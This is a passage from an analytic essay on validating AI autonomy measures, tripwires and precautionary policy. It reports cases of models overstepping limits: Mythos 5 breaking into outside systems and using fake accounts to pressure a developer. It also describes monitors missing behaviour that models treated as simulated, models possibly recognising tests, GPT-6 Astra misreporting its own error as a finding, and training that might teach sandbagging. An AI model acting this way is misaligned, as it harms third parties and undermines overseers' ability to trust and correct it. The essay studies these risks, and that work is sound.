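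After the incidents, developers built tests that resembled them. In Anthropic's re-creation of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident as the basis for its test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target. These tests may well be useful, but they don't count as having predicted the incidents they were based on.

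Test results may not carry over to other incidents. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of its eight production models, including Mythos 5, carried it out. Only a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack, in 38% of runs. A developer who relied on that simulation alone would have concluded that Mythos 5 was safe.

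The newer models' better results are also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models recognizing more often when they are being tested. In Anthropic's re-creation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A simulation cannot show whether this is good judgment or a habit that would be disastrous on a real network.

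The incidents also let Anthropic check its monitors, the automated systems that watch for dangerous behavior. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The safeguards against hacking on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three of the main incidents. That is reassuring, but it also illustrates the problem of prevented outcomes, because with the safeguards on there would have been no break-ins to compare with anyone's scores.

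### Tests on real work

Measures of AI autonomy can be compared with controlled tests on real work. In METR's randomized trial of early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects that they knew well, and could use AI tools only on a randomly chosen subset. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. The leading models of the time had time horizons of about an hour, so respectable scores on self-contained tasks coincided with a slowdown on real ones.

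That result is now out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, and developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). METR considered the estimate unreliable and thought it probably understated the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not submit the tasks on which it would help them most. Control groups become harder to find as AI tools become more useful.

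Both studies measured how much AI helps a person, not what it can do alone. Their most lasting result is that developers were wrong even about whether AI helped or hindered their own work, so staff surveys are a poor substitute for measurement. METR raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

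In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work to complete alone, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied Epoch's standards for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

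One of the failures bears directly on autonomy. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities, without noticing that its own setting had caused them.

In November, Hong tested newer models on Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. A tripwire based on the index would treat the two models alike, but a tripwire based on real work might fire for only one of them.

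Part of the gap may arise because an overall index hides differences between fields. Lee compared the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Chance may also explain some of the gap. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on an average over 11 tasks is about 17 points.

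Another test of professional work gives the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 14 data suppliers, in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they considered it bad at software engineering. Researchers therefore cannot validate an autonomy measure against "real work" as a single standard. To judge whether a model could run a botnet, they would want tasks similar to running one, and neither drafting research articles nor practicing law is very similar.

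Low scores on professional work are also less reassuring than they look. An employer needs nearly every piece of work to be good, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If an agent has a 20% chance of getting past an obstacle on each independent attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Mythos 5 failed to buy a phone number but still got its email account. PyPI had to deal with the model's last attempt, even though Epoch's graders would have marked down its first.

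### Safe tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones

Evaluators cannot ethically ask a model to attack a hospital, so they use safer "proxy" tasks and assume that the results carry over. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to check that assumption. Their subject is how much AI helps people to do harm, but the same method could apply to autonomous agents. They measure the help as a ratio,

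U = performance with AI / performance without AI,

so that U = 2 means that AI doubles a person's performance.

The protocol starts with a set of task pairs, each consisting of a proxy and the dangerous "target" task it stands for. Researchers measure U on both tasks in each pair and calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. They also describe each task by 18 numbers, such as how much expertise it needs and how reversible its effects are, and use these to calculate how similar the two tasks are. With enough pairs, they can estimate how similar a proxy must be to its target before it is likely to be valid. To judge a proxy for a new dangerous task, they would then need only its similarity to that task.

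Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25 in their appendix, citing standards in behavioral science. This is a low threshold, because at that correlation one quantity accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other. Their main text gives a stricter example, in which the proxy must account for more than 25% of the variation in new data, which requires a correlation above 0.5.

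The table shows how well evaluators could catch the most dangerous tenth of cases at each correlation between proxy and target results, assuming both follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Dangerous cases caught by flagging the top tenth on the proxy | Share of all cases they must flag to catch 90% of the dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 19% | about 79% |
| 0.5 | 32% | about 60% |

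At 0.25, the proxy is only a little better than choosing at random. That threshold might be reasonable for deciding which proxies to study further, or for one of several tests that evaluators use together. It is much too low when evaluators rely on a single test to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

Even a high correlation would leave the level of danger uncertain. If AI helped ten times as much on every target task as on its proxy, the correlation would be perfect, but a tripwire set by assuming equal results would be wrong by a factor of ten. For autonomous agents, evaluators also need to know whether the models that do better on the proxy do better on the target, which they cannot learn from a correlation across tasks.

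The protocol is so far only a proposal. In a worked example about biological threats, Vaccaro and colleagues compare a proxy task, designing a way to make a harmless protein, with a target task, planning to acquire dangerous materials. They calculate a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But they chose the parameters for illustration, and the same parameters would give a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid. The two tasks also differ most in potential scale (0.2 for the proxy and 0.8 for the target) and reversibility (0.8 and 0.4), the features that matter most for a catastrophe.

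Data will be hard to get. It takes about 62 pairs to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from zero at the usual 95% level. Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine public evaluations of AI help on harmful tasks, some with as few as eight participants in each group. Measuring U on the target also means having people attempt the dangerous task, which the proxy was meant to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating proxies on similar but safer tasks first and extending the results from there, so there would still be no data on the most dangerous tasks.

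Researchers can let an AI agent attempt much more of the real task in an autonomy test than they could let a person attempt with a pathogen. In a sealed network, the agent could try to obtain servers, copy itself and stay running while security staff try to remove it. Researchers could then check whether time horizons predict how long different models avoid removal.

### Reassurance that rests on limited capabilities

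The quality of these measures matters more because current judgments of safety depend on them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

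The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. Still, their reasoning shows how much a risk estimate can depend on capability measures. If nobody can show that a model is well-behaved or that the safeguards would hold, the only remaining reason to think the risk is low is that the model could not do much damage if it tried. Suppose evaluators can say only that a capable model would have at most a 25% chance of both wanting to cause a catastrophe and getting the opportunity. If there is a 2% chance that the model is capable, the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.5%. If the capability tests have missed something and the true chance is 40%, the risk could be as high as 10%.

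The tests are least reliable for the best models, which matter most here. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. It also notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists among its limitations that they might have stronger ones than Anthropic believes. In November, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models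 had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

A judgment that a model is harmless because it is weak cannot apply to a more capable successor, although a judgment based on good behavior might apply if the successor's training is similar.

### Predictions recorded before release

All this evidence concerns outcomes milder than the ones that worry people most. Using it to predict a catastrophe requires assuming that whatever makes a score predict small harms also makes it predict large ones. Better evidence can make that assumption safer, and one of the easiest ways to get it is to record predictions before each release.

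Cotra's forecast of time horizons shows how a written prediction can be checked against later results. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra publicly called the forecast much too conservative. Without the written record, Cotra could easily have remembered expecting fast progress. But the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to do much to distinguish between rival forecasts. Even an accurate forecast of a test score would not by itself show whether the score predicts harm.

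Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check against outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard on which a group of AI models estimates the chances of catastrophic events. The paper cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. If the true chance were 3%, the most likely result would still be no catastrophe, and nobody could tell from that result which figure was right.

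The most useful predictions would concern serious outcomes that happen often enough to count. Before a release, evaluators could state the probability that a model will break into an outside system in the next thousand runs of a given test, or that it will keep itself running for a week in a sealed network. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a related method for human misuse. Researchers would fit a formula to older models' benchmark scores, use it to forecast how much a new model will help people do harm, and check the forecasts with occasional trials.

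A standard way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that 4 of 20 models cause a break-in. A forecaster who ignores the autonomy scores and gives every model a 20% chance gets 0.16. Another forecaster uses the autonomy scores to give eight models a 50% chance and the other twelve no chance. If all four break-ins come from the group of eight, the second forecaster gets 0.10. The improvement measures how much the autonomy scores help predict break-ins, and it can be calculated before any catastrophe. Twenty models is a small sample, though, and developers would have to report attempts that safeguards stopped as well as successful break-ins.

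Predictions from autonomy scores would be most informative if they covered outcomes of increasing severity, such as small break-ins, larger ones, and how long an agent survives against skilled defenders. The more of these outcomes the scores predicted, the less evaluators would have to assume about catastrophes. If the predictions failed beyond some level of severity, evaluators would know roughly where to stop trusting the scores.

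The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about the upper part of that range. In Anthropic's four cases, a single copy of a model worked alone on the exercise it had been given and did not try to hide its actions. Mythos 5 went further in AISI's test and used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. An AI that caused a lasting loss of control would probably have to coordinate many copies, conceal its actions and keep going while people tried to shut it down. Evaluators can test each of these abilities in a sealed environment, and could record in advance how well they expect each new model to do.

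## Whether uncertainty is a reason to act

Waiting for outcome data is a bad policy when the outcome may be a catastrophe, but that does not justify every precaution. A developer that delays a release because of a high autonomy score gives up whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, and the delay may not make anyone safer. To justify a precaution, someone has to compare it with the alternatives and count the harm it might do.

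### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about unproven dangers for decades, mostly under the name of the "precautionary principle". Under the weak version, which appears in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists partly adopted the strong version in the 1998 Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

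In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls the weak version of the precautionary principle a truism, since no rational society demands certainty before it takes precautions. It is still useful against people who do demand certainty, including anyone who wants an autonomy measure fully validated before acting on it. But it does not settle which precautions are cost-effective, and that is usually what people disagree about. One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. It would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives annually. Each life saved would therefore have cost between about $2 million and $40 million, and the weak principle does not help anyone choose within that range.

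Sunstein's main objection is to the strong version, which he thinks forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions carry risks too. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from untested medicines but deprives others of treatments that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A strict arsenic limit could force small water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells with far more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time, usually the newer or more vivid one. Withholding an AI model that is good at finding software flaws might prevent attacks, but it might also leave defenders without the tool they need to fix those flaws first.

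One reply is that the strong principle is about who has to produce the evidence. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it as a way of making firms research the risks of their products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the burden of proof may require showing safety only to some agreed standard, not with certainty. This is a good answer if firms can meet the standard. But the available measures may not be able to show that the most capable AI models are safe to any demanding standard. In that case, shifting the burden of proof amounts to a ban, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

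### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's proportionality

The philosopher Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, keeps the strong version's concern with the worst case but limits it to certain situations. His starting point is the "maximin" rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. Offered a choice between an option that pays 7 or 6 and one that pays 15 or 5, it picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies it only when four conditions hold:

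1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or only very insecurely.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

AI may well satisfy the first, third and fourth conditions. The second is harder to satisfy and depends on the precaution, because precautions that give up little tend not to guarantee a minimum outcome. An extra month of testing gives up little, but it does not guarantee that catastrophe will be avoided. A worldwide ban on more capable models would come closer to a guarantee, but it would give up new medicines and much else that people care about a great deal.

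Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. A precaution that has almost no drawbacks and is sure to prevent a catastrophe is justified under nearly any sensible rule. Real policy usually involves hard trade-offs, and Gardiner's principle is little help with those.

Steel's own version lets people adjust how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. Two requirements govern how these parts fit together. Consistency requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Steel argues that unchecked climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon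 tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. The rule then supports the tax without also forbidding it, which answers Sunstein's objection.

Better protection against the theft of an AI model easily passes the consistency test, because it is hard to think of a plausible way that such protection could cause a catastrophe. A long pause by a single developer is less certain to pass, since a less careful rival could take the lead.

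In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson raises two problems. First, Steel leaves "catastrophe" vague, so people can make a precaution pass or fail by choosing what to call catastrophic. Second, Steel's approach can count the same harm two or three times, because cautious scientists pass their findings to regulators who then apply a cautious rule. This double counting could easily happen with autonomy measures. If evaluators double a model's time horizon to allow for poor elicitation, and the developer halves its threshold for the same reason, the combined margin is a factor of four, which neither of them chose.

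### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a more exact reason for caution. When better information is coming, a reversible choice has an extra benefit over an irreversible one, because people can change it once they learn more. Economists call this benefit "option value".

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The developer cannot get them back once others have copied them. The model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case publication brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publication causes a net loss of 60 in whichever period it happens. Tests will reveal which is true by the end of the first period.

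| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +20 | −60 | +4 |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish, because 4 is more than 0. Waiting is better than either because it avoids the loss of 60, although the developer loses a period's benefit. The developer should be willing to give up as much as 4 to keep the choice open.

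Waiting loses its advantage if no information arrives. Publishing after the wait would then have an expected value of −4 (8 in benefits minus 12 in expected harm), so the developer would not publish and would get 0. It would have done better to publish at the start.

Real tests fall between these extremes. If a test catches a share d of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, waiting and then following the test is worth

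8(1 − f) − 12(1 − d).

With no false alarms, this exceeds the 4 from publishing now only if the test catches more than two-thirds of dangerous models. A test that catches all of them still has to clear at least half of the harmless ones. The option-value argument therefore still depends on the test's validity, and an unvalidated measure could fall on either side of these limits. A developer that delays a release also needs some reason to think it will know more at the end of the delay, such as trials it is running in a sealed network or research that someone else is doing.

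A precaution that produces information is therefore easier to justify than one that only provides more time. In Randall's version of the precautionary principle, as described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more evidence a precaution is likely to generate, the less evidence people should need before taking it.

Publishing now becomes the better choice when waiting would give up a large enough benefit. If the first period's benefit were 20 instead of 10, perhaps because the model could help during an epidemic, publishing now would be worth 12, while waiting would still be worth 8. The two choices are equal when the first period's benefit is 15.

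It also reverses when people can undo the release, as when a company offers a model through its own servers and can withdraw it. If a dangerous model would do only 10 of damage before the company noticed and shut it off, releasing it now would have an expected value of 14, compared with 8 for waiting, and would also provide information. This is a good argument for gradual releases of models whose failures are small and visible. The argument does not hold if the first failure could be a catastrophe, or if the model could copy itself elsewhere before anyone shut it off.

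Delay can be hard to undo as well. A postponement with an end date keeps the choice open, but a law may stay in force long after the evidence has changed, and a company that falls behind may never catch up.

### The arrhythmia trial

Medicine provides a hard case for anyone who favors acting on plausible indicators. Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal heart rhythm. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of these patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths.

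The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. In 1989, they stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that even deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely with treatment.

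Extra heartbeats were a useful indicator, since patients who had more of them were more likely to die. But nobody had shown that suppressing them would save lives. An indicator can predict outcomes well even when the response to it does harm, so validating measures of AI autonomy would not show whether acting on them helps.

Unlike most AI precautions, the drugs acted on the indicator itself, and the trial showed that a patient's readings could improve while the risk of death rose. Stronger security and monitoring reduce a model's opportunity to do harm without changing its autonomy score. Some AI precautions do resemble the drugs, however. A developer might train a model until it scores lower on the autonomy test, and the training might teach the model to do badly on tests without making it less capable elsewhere. The developer would then relax its safeguards because the score had fallen.

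The drugs themselves were also dangerous, and doctors gave them to people who were already at risk. It is harder to see how better protection against theft could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The trial is a stronger warning against a ban or a long pause, because these have larger side effects.

A harmful AI precaution could go unnoticed for much longer than the doctors' mistake did, because nobody can run a controlled trial on AI catastrophes. Investigators found the doctors' mistake by comparing about 1,500 patients and counting deaths within a year. Without the placebo group, each death would have looked like a result of the heart disease. AI developers can at least test parts of their precautions, for example by checking in a sealed network whether a safeguard stops an agent or just makes its actions harder to see.

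The trial also isn't a reason to wait until many patients have died. The doctors could have tested the drugs on a small group before giving them to many, and option value would have been a reason to do so because the information was only months away. The same reasoning applies to AI when a precaution can be tested quickly.

Money may have played a part too. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's view that the case is an example of massive sponsorship bias, with drug companies' financial interests distorting the evidence. Those companies gained when doctors acted on the indicator, whereas AI developers have mixed incentives. A high score is good advertising, but a finding that the model is dangerous can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release.

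Applying the trial's results to anything else calls for some caution. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied them too broadly even among heart patients, including some quite unlike those in the trial.

### Unreliable probabilities

So far, the argument for precaution has needed at least a rough probability of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not use such estimates for human extinction. They identify three ways to justify a probability and argue that each fails.

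No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI for us to estimate its probability from historical data. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids partly from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI progress and how people will govern it. Estimates therefore rely on personal judgment, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while a quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less and another quarter said 12% or more. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

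A good track record does not help much, because it is almost no evidence of how well someone judges very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be confident that the other would get a better Brier score. They also argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that reasonable people do not have to accept a forecaster's high guess as one.

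Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Stating numbers also makes changes of mind visible. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by February 11, 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. On February 9, Al Jazeera had published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is a fair defense of forecasting but a weak argument for estimating the risk of extinction, because wars have many precedents and this forecast could be checked within months.

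A better reply is that many decisions do not need a precise number. They depend on whether the risk is above the action probability, the level at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. If a precaution is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is above 0.1%, the median AI expert and the median specialist forecaster would both support it, despite disagreeing by a factor of eight. If another precaution is worthwhile only above 5%, most people in both groups would reject it, and the minority in favor could not show that their figure was right. The objection is therefore strong against very burdensome precautions but weak against minor ones.

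Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Protecting models from theft is probably such a policy, since companies have commercial reasons to do it anyway.

Their objection also doesn't extend to forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular benchmarks. They approve of these, though they warn that many benchmarks are poor guides to real-world effects. Whether a model can keep itself running for a week on rented servers is much closer to a milestone than to a prediction of extinction, and evaluators can test it. A tripwire on that ability can work without an estimate of the chance of extinction. But its designers need some idea of how much harm could follow to decide how burdensome the response should be, so the unreliable numbers still matter for that decision.

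### Pausing alone

The other objection is that one developer acting alone may not make society safer. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

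This is a specific case of Sunstein's objection, because the precaution creates a substitute risk. In the publishing example, waiting was worth 4 more than publishing now. Suppose a careless rival could cause a loss of 60. Waiting would lose its advantage if it raised the chance of that loss by 4/60, or about 7 percentage points. Whether a real pause would have so large an effect depends on how far ahead the developer is, how much less careful its rivals are, and whether they would respond by speeding up, slowing down or changing nothing.

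Nobody has validated those estimates either. Anthropic is asking people to act on the plausible but unproven danger that a pause would backfire. That is legitimate, but the claim deserves as much scrutiny as a high autonomy score, especially since the company benefits commercially from the conclusion. Any leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay development. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided there is strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can make such an argument. These conditions fit the logic of the objection, since a company with a long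 lead loses little by waiting. But a single careless competitor near the frontier would release Anthropic from both promises, and if every developer adopted the second, none would have to be the first to delay.

Williams and Freund give the main reply in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI. They argue that a pause would be a credible signal that the company believes the danger is serious, because pausing is expensive. It could also push others to solve the collective problem. Admitting to high risk in a report that justifies a release would not have the same effect. The signal could fail if the evidence is an unvalidated score, because rivals and governments may decide that the company has misread its own test.

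Williams and Freund nonetheless came to see the change more favorably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the earlier policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors did not take similar measures. The earlier policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very disruptive response. This is a serious problem for an unvalidated measure because its results leave so much room for judgment. The company might interpret them more honestly if the required response were milder.

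The objection applies to precautions that would make a developer lose its lead, such as long pauses, and hardly at all to publishing test results, watching AI agents more closely inside the company or letting outsiders check the company's reasoning. It also applies differently to governments, which can impose a pause on all the developers in their territory at once. Williams and Freund conclude that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has. A national rule would still leave foreign competitors free to continue, so the strength of the objection would depend on how close those competitors were and whether their governments would agree to similar limits.

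## How tripwires and early warnings are designed

With a tripwire, a developer decides in advance how it will respond to a worrying test score. A developer that waits for the score will probably decide badly, because the release date may be close and staff will be under pressure to explain the score away.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the basic form of these commitments. A developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they aren't ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, saw it as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who expect it late or never would have to accept little beyond testing. By September 2024, Google DeepMind,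 OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed commitments of this kind.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help from it. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

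### The five parts of a tripwire

To work in practice, a tripwire needs an indicator to measure, a threshold, someone to decide whether a model has reached that threshold, a response, and a procedure for reviewing the tripwire later. METR's 2024 example protocol for autonomous AI addresses each of these.

The indicator is the protocol's score, measured in hours of human work. METR preferred a continuous score to a pass-or-fail test because developers can forecast it and see how close they are to a threshold. METR also wanted someone to read the transcripts of failed attempts, in case a software bug had stopped the model. A small team could do all this in about a month for a few million dollars.

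Tests that are practical to run usually measure something easier than the dangerous task. In Karnofsky's example, the ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the AI model and see whether they could make a biological weapon. Nobody would run that experiment, so evaluators might ask the model questions about biology instead. As with autonomy tests, a low score is more informative than a high one, so a model that scores high needs a harder test.

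Setting the threshold under METR's protocol requires three judgments: how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, how likely an agent with a given score is to cause one, and how much the score could rise with more training or better tools. METR did not think it could defend a complete set of thresholds, but it offered one "very conservative" bound, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer scaled it up fourfold. An agent that completes every task of up to an hour and nothing longer scores just over one hour.

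Suppose the developer sets its threshold at one hour, and its model scores 0.7 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.2. Because the interval includes the threshold, METR would have the evaluators either treat the model as above the threshold or run all the tasks again. If all the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, four times as many runs would narrow the interval to roughly 0.5 to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the model would pass. Evaluators who repeat the tests until the model passes will sometimes get that result by luck, so they have to correct for when they stop.

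METR wanted the outcome to depend as little as possible on a small group's judgment and to be checkable by an outside evaluator. The developer might run the tests itself and let an outside body announce the result.

If the model does not pass, METR often suggests pausing to develop better tests, which it thought made more sense than spending heavily to reduce a risk that might not exist. But a developer that writes new tests after a bad result has a strong motive to write ones that give a better result. The review procedure is therefore important, and METR wanted independent experts and, where possible, the public to examine the new tests. The developer in the example could promise to get outside approval of each new test before running it on the model.

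### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" in the first version of its safety framework, and planned to run them often enough to get warning before a model became dangerous. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), defines "Critical Capability Levels", which correspond to danger levels, and places an "alert threshold" below each one. The alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The right gap between the two therefore depends on how fast models are improving and how often the company tests them.

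In an early case from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's statement that a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place. The company released the model and used the remaining time to prepare, which is how an early-warning threshold should work.

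Google DeepMind's response plan may include changing the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The plan need not include new safeguards. Changing the threshold is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but the option also lets the company respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it, which is the problem METR had warned about.

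The critical levels most relevant to autonomy concern AI research, and OpenAI has comparable ones.

| Level | What a model must do to reach it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI development until progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | Security level 4 |
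| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The numbered security levels correspond to a scale from the research organization RAND. Google DeepMind also requires a written safety case before it releases a model at either of its levels or uses such a model internally in high-risk ways. It does not require one before training the model further.

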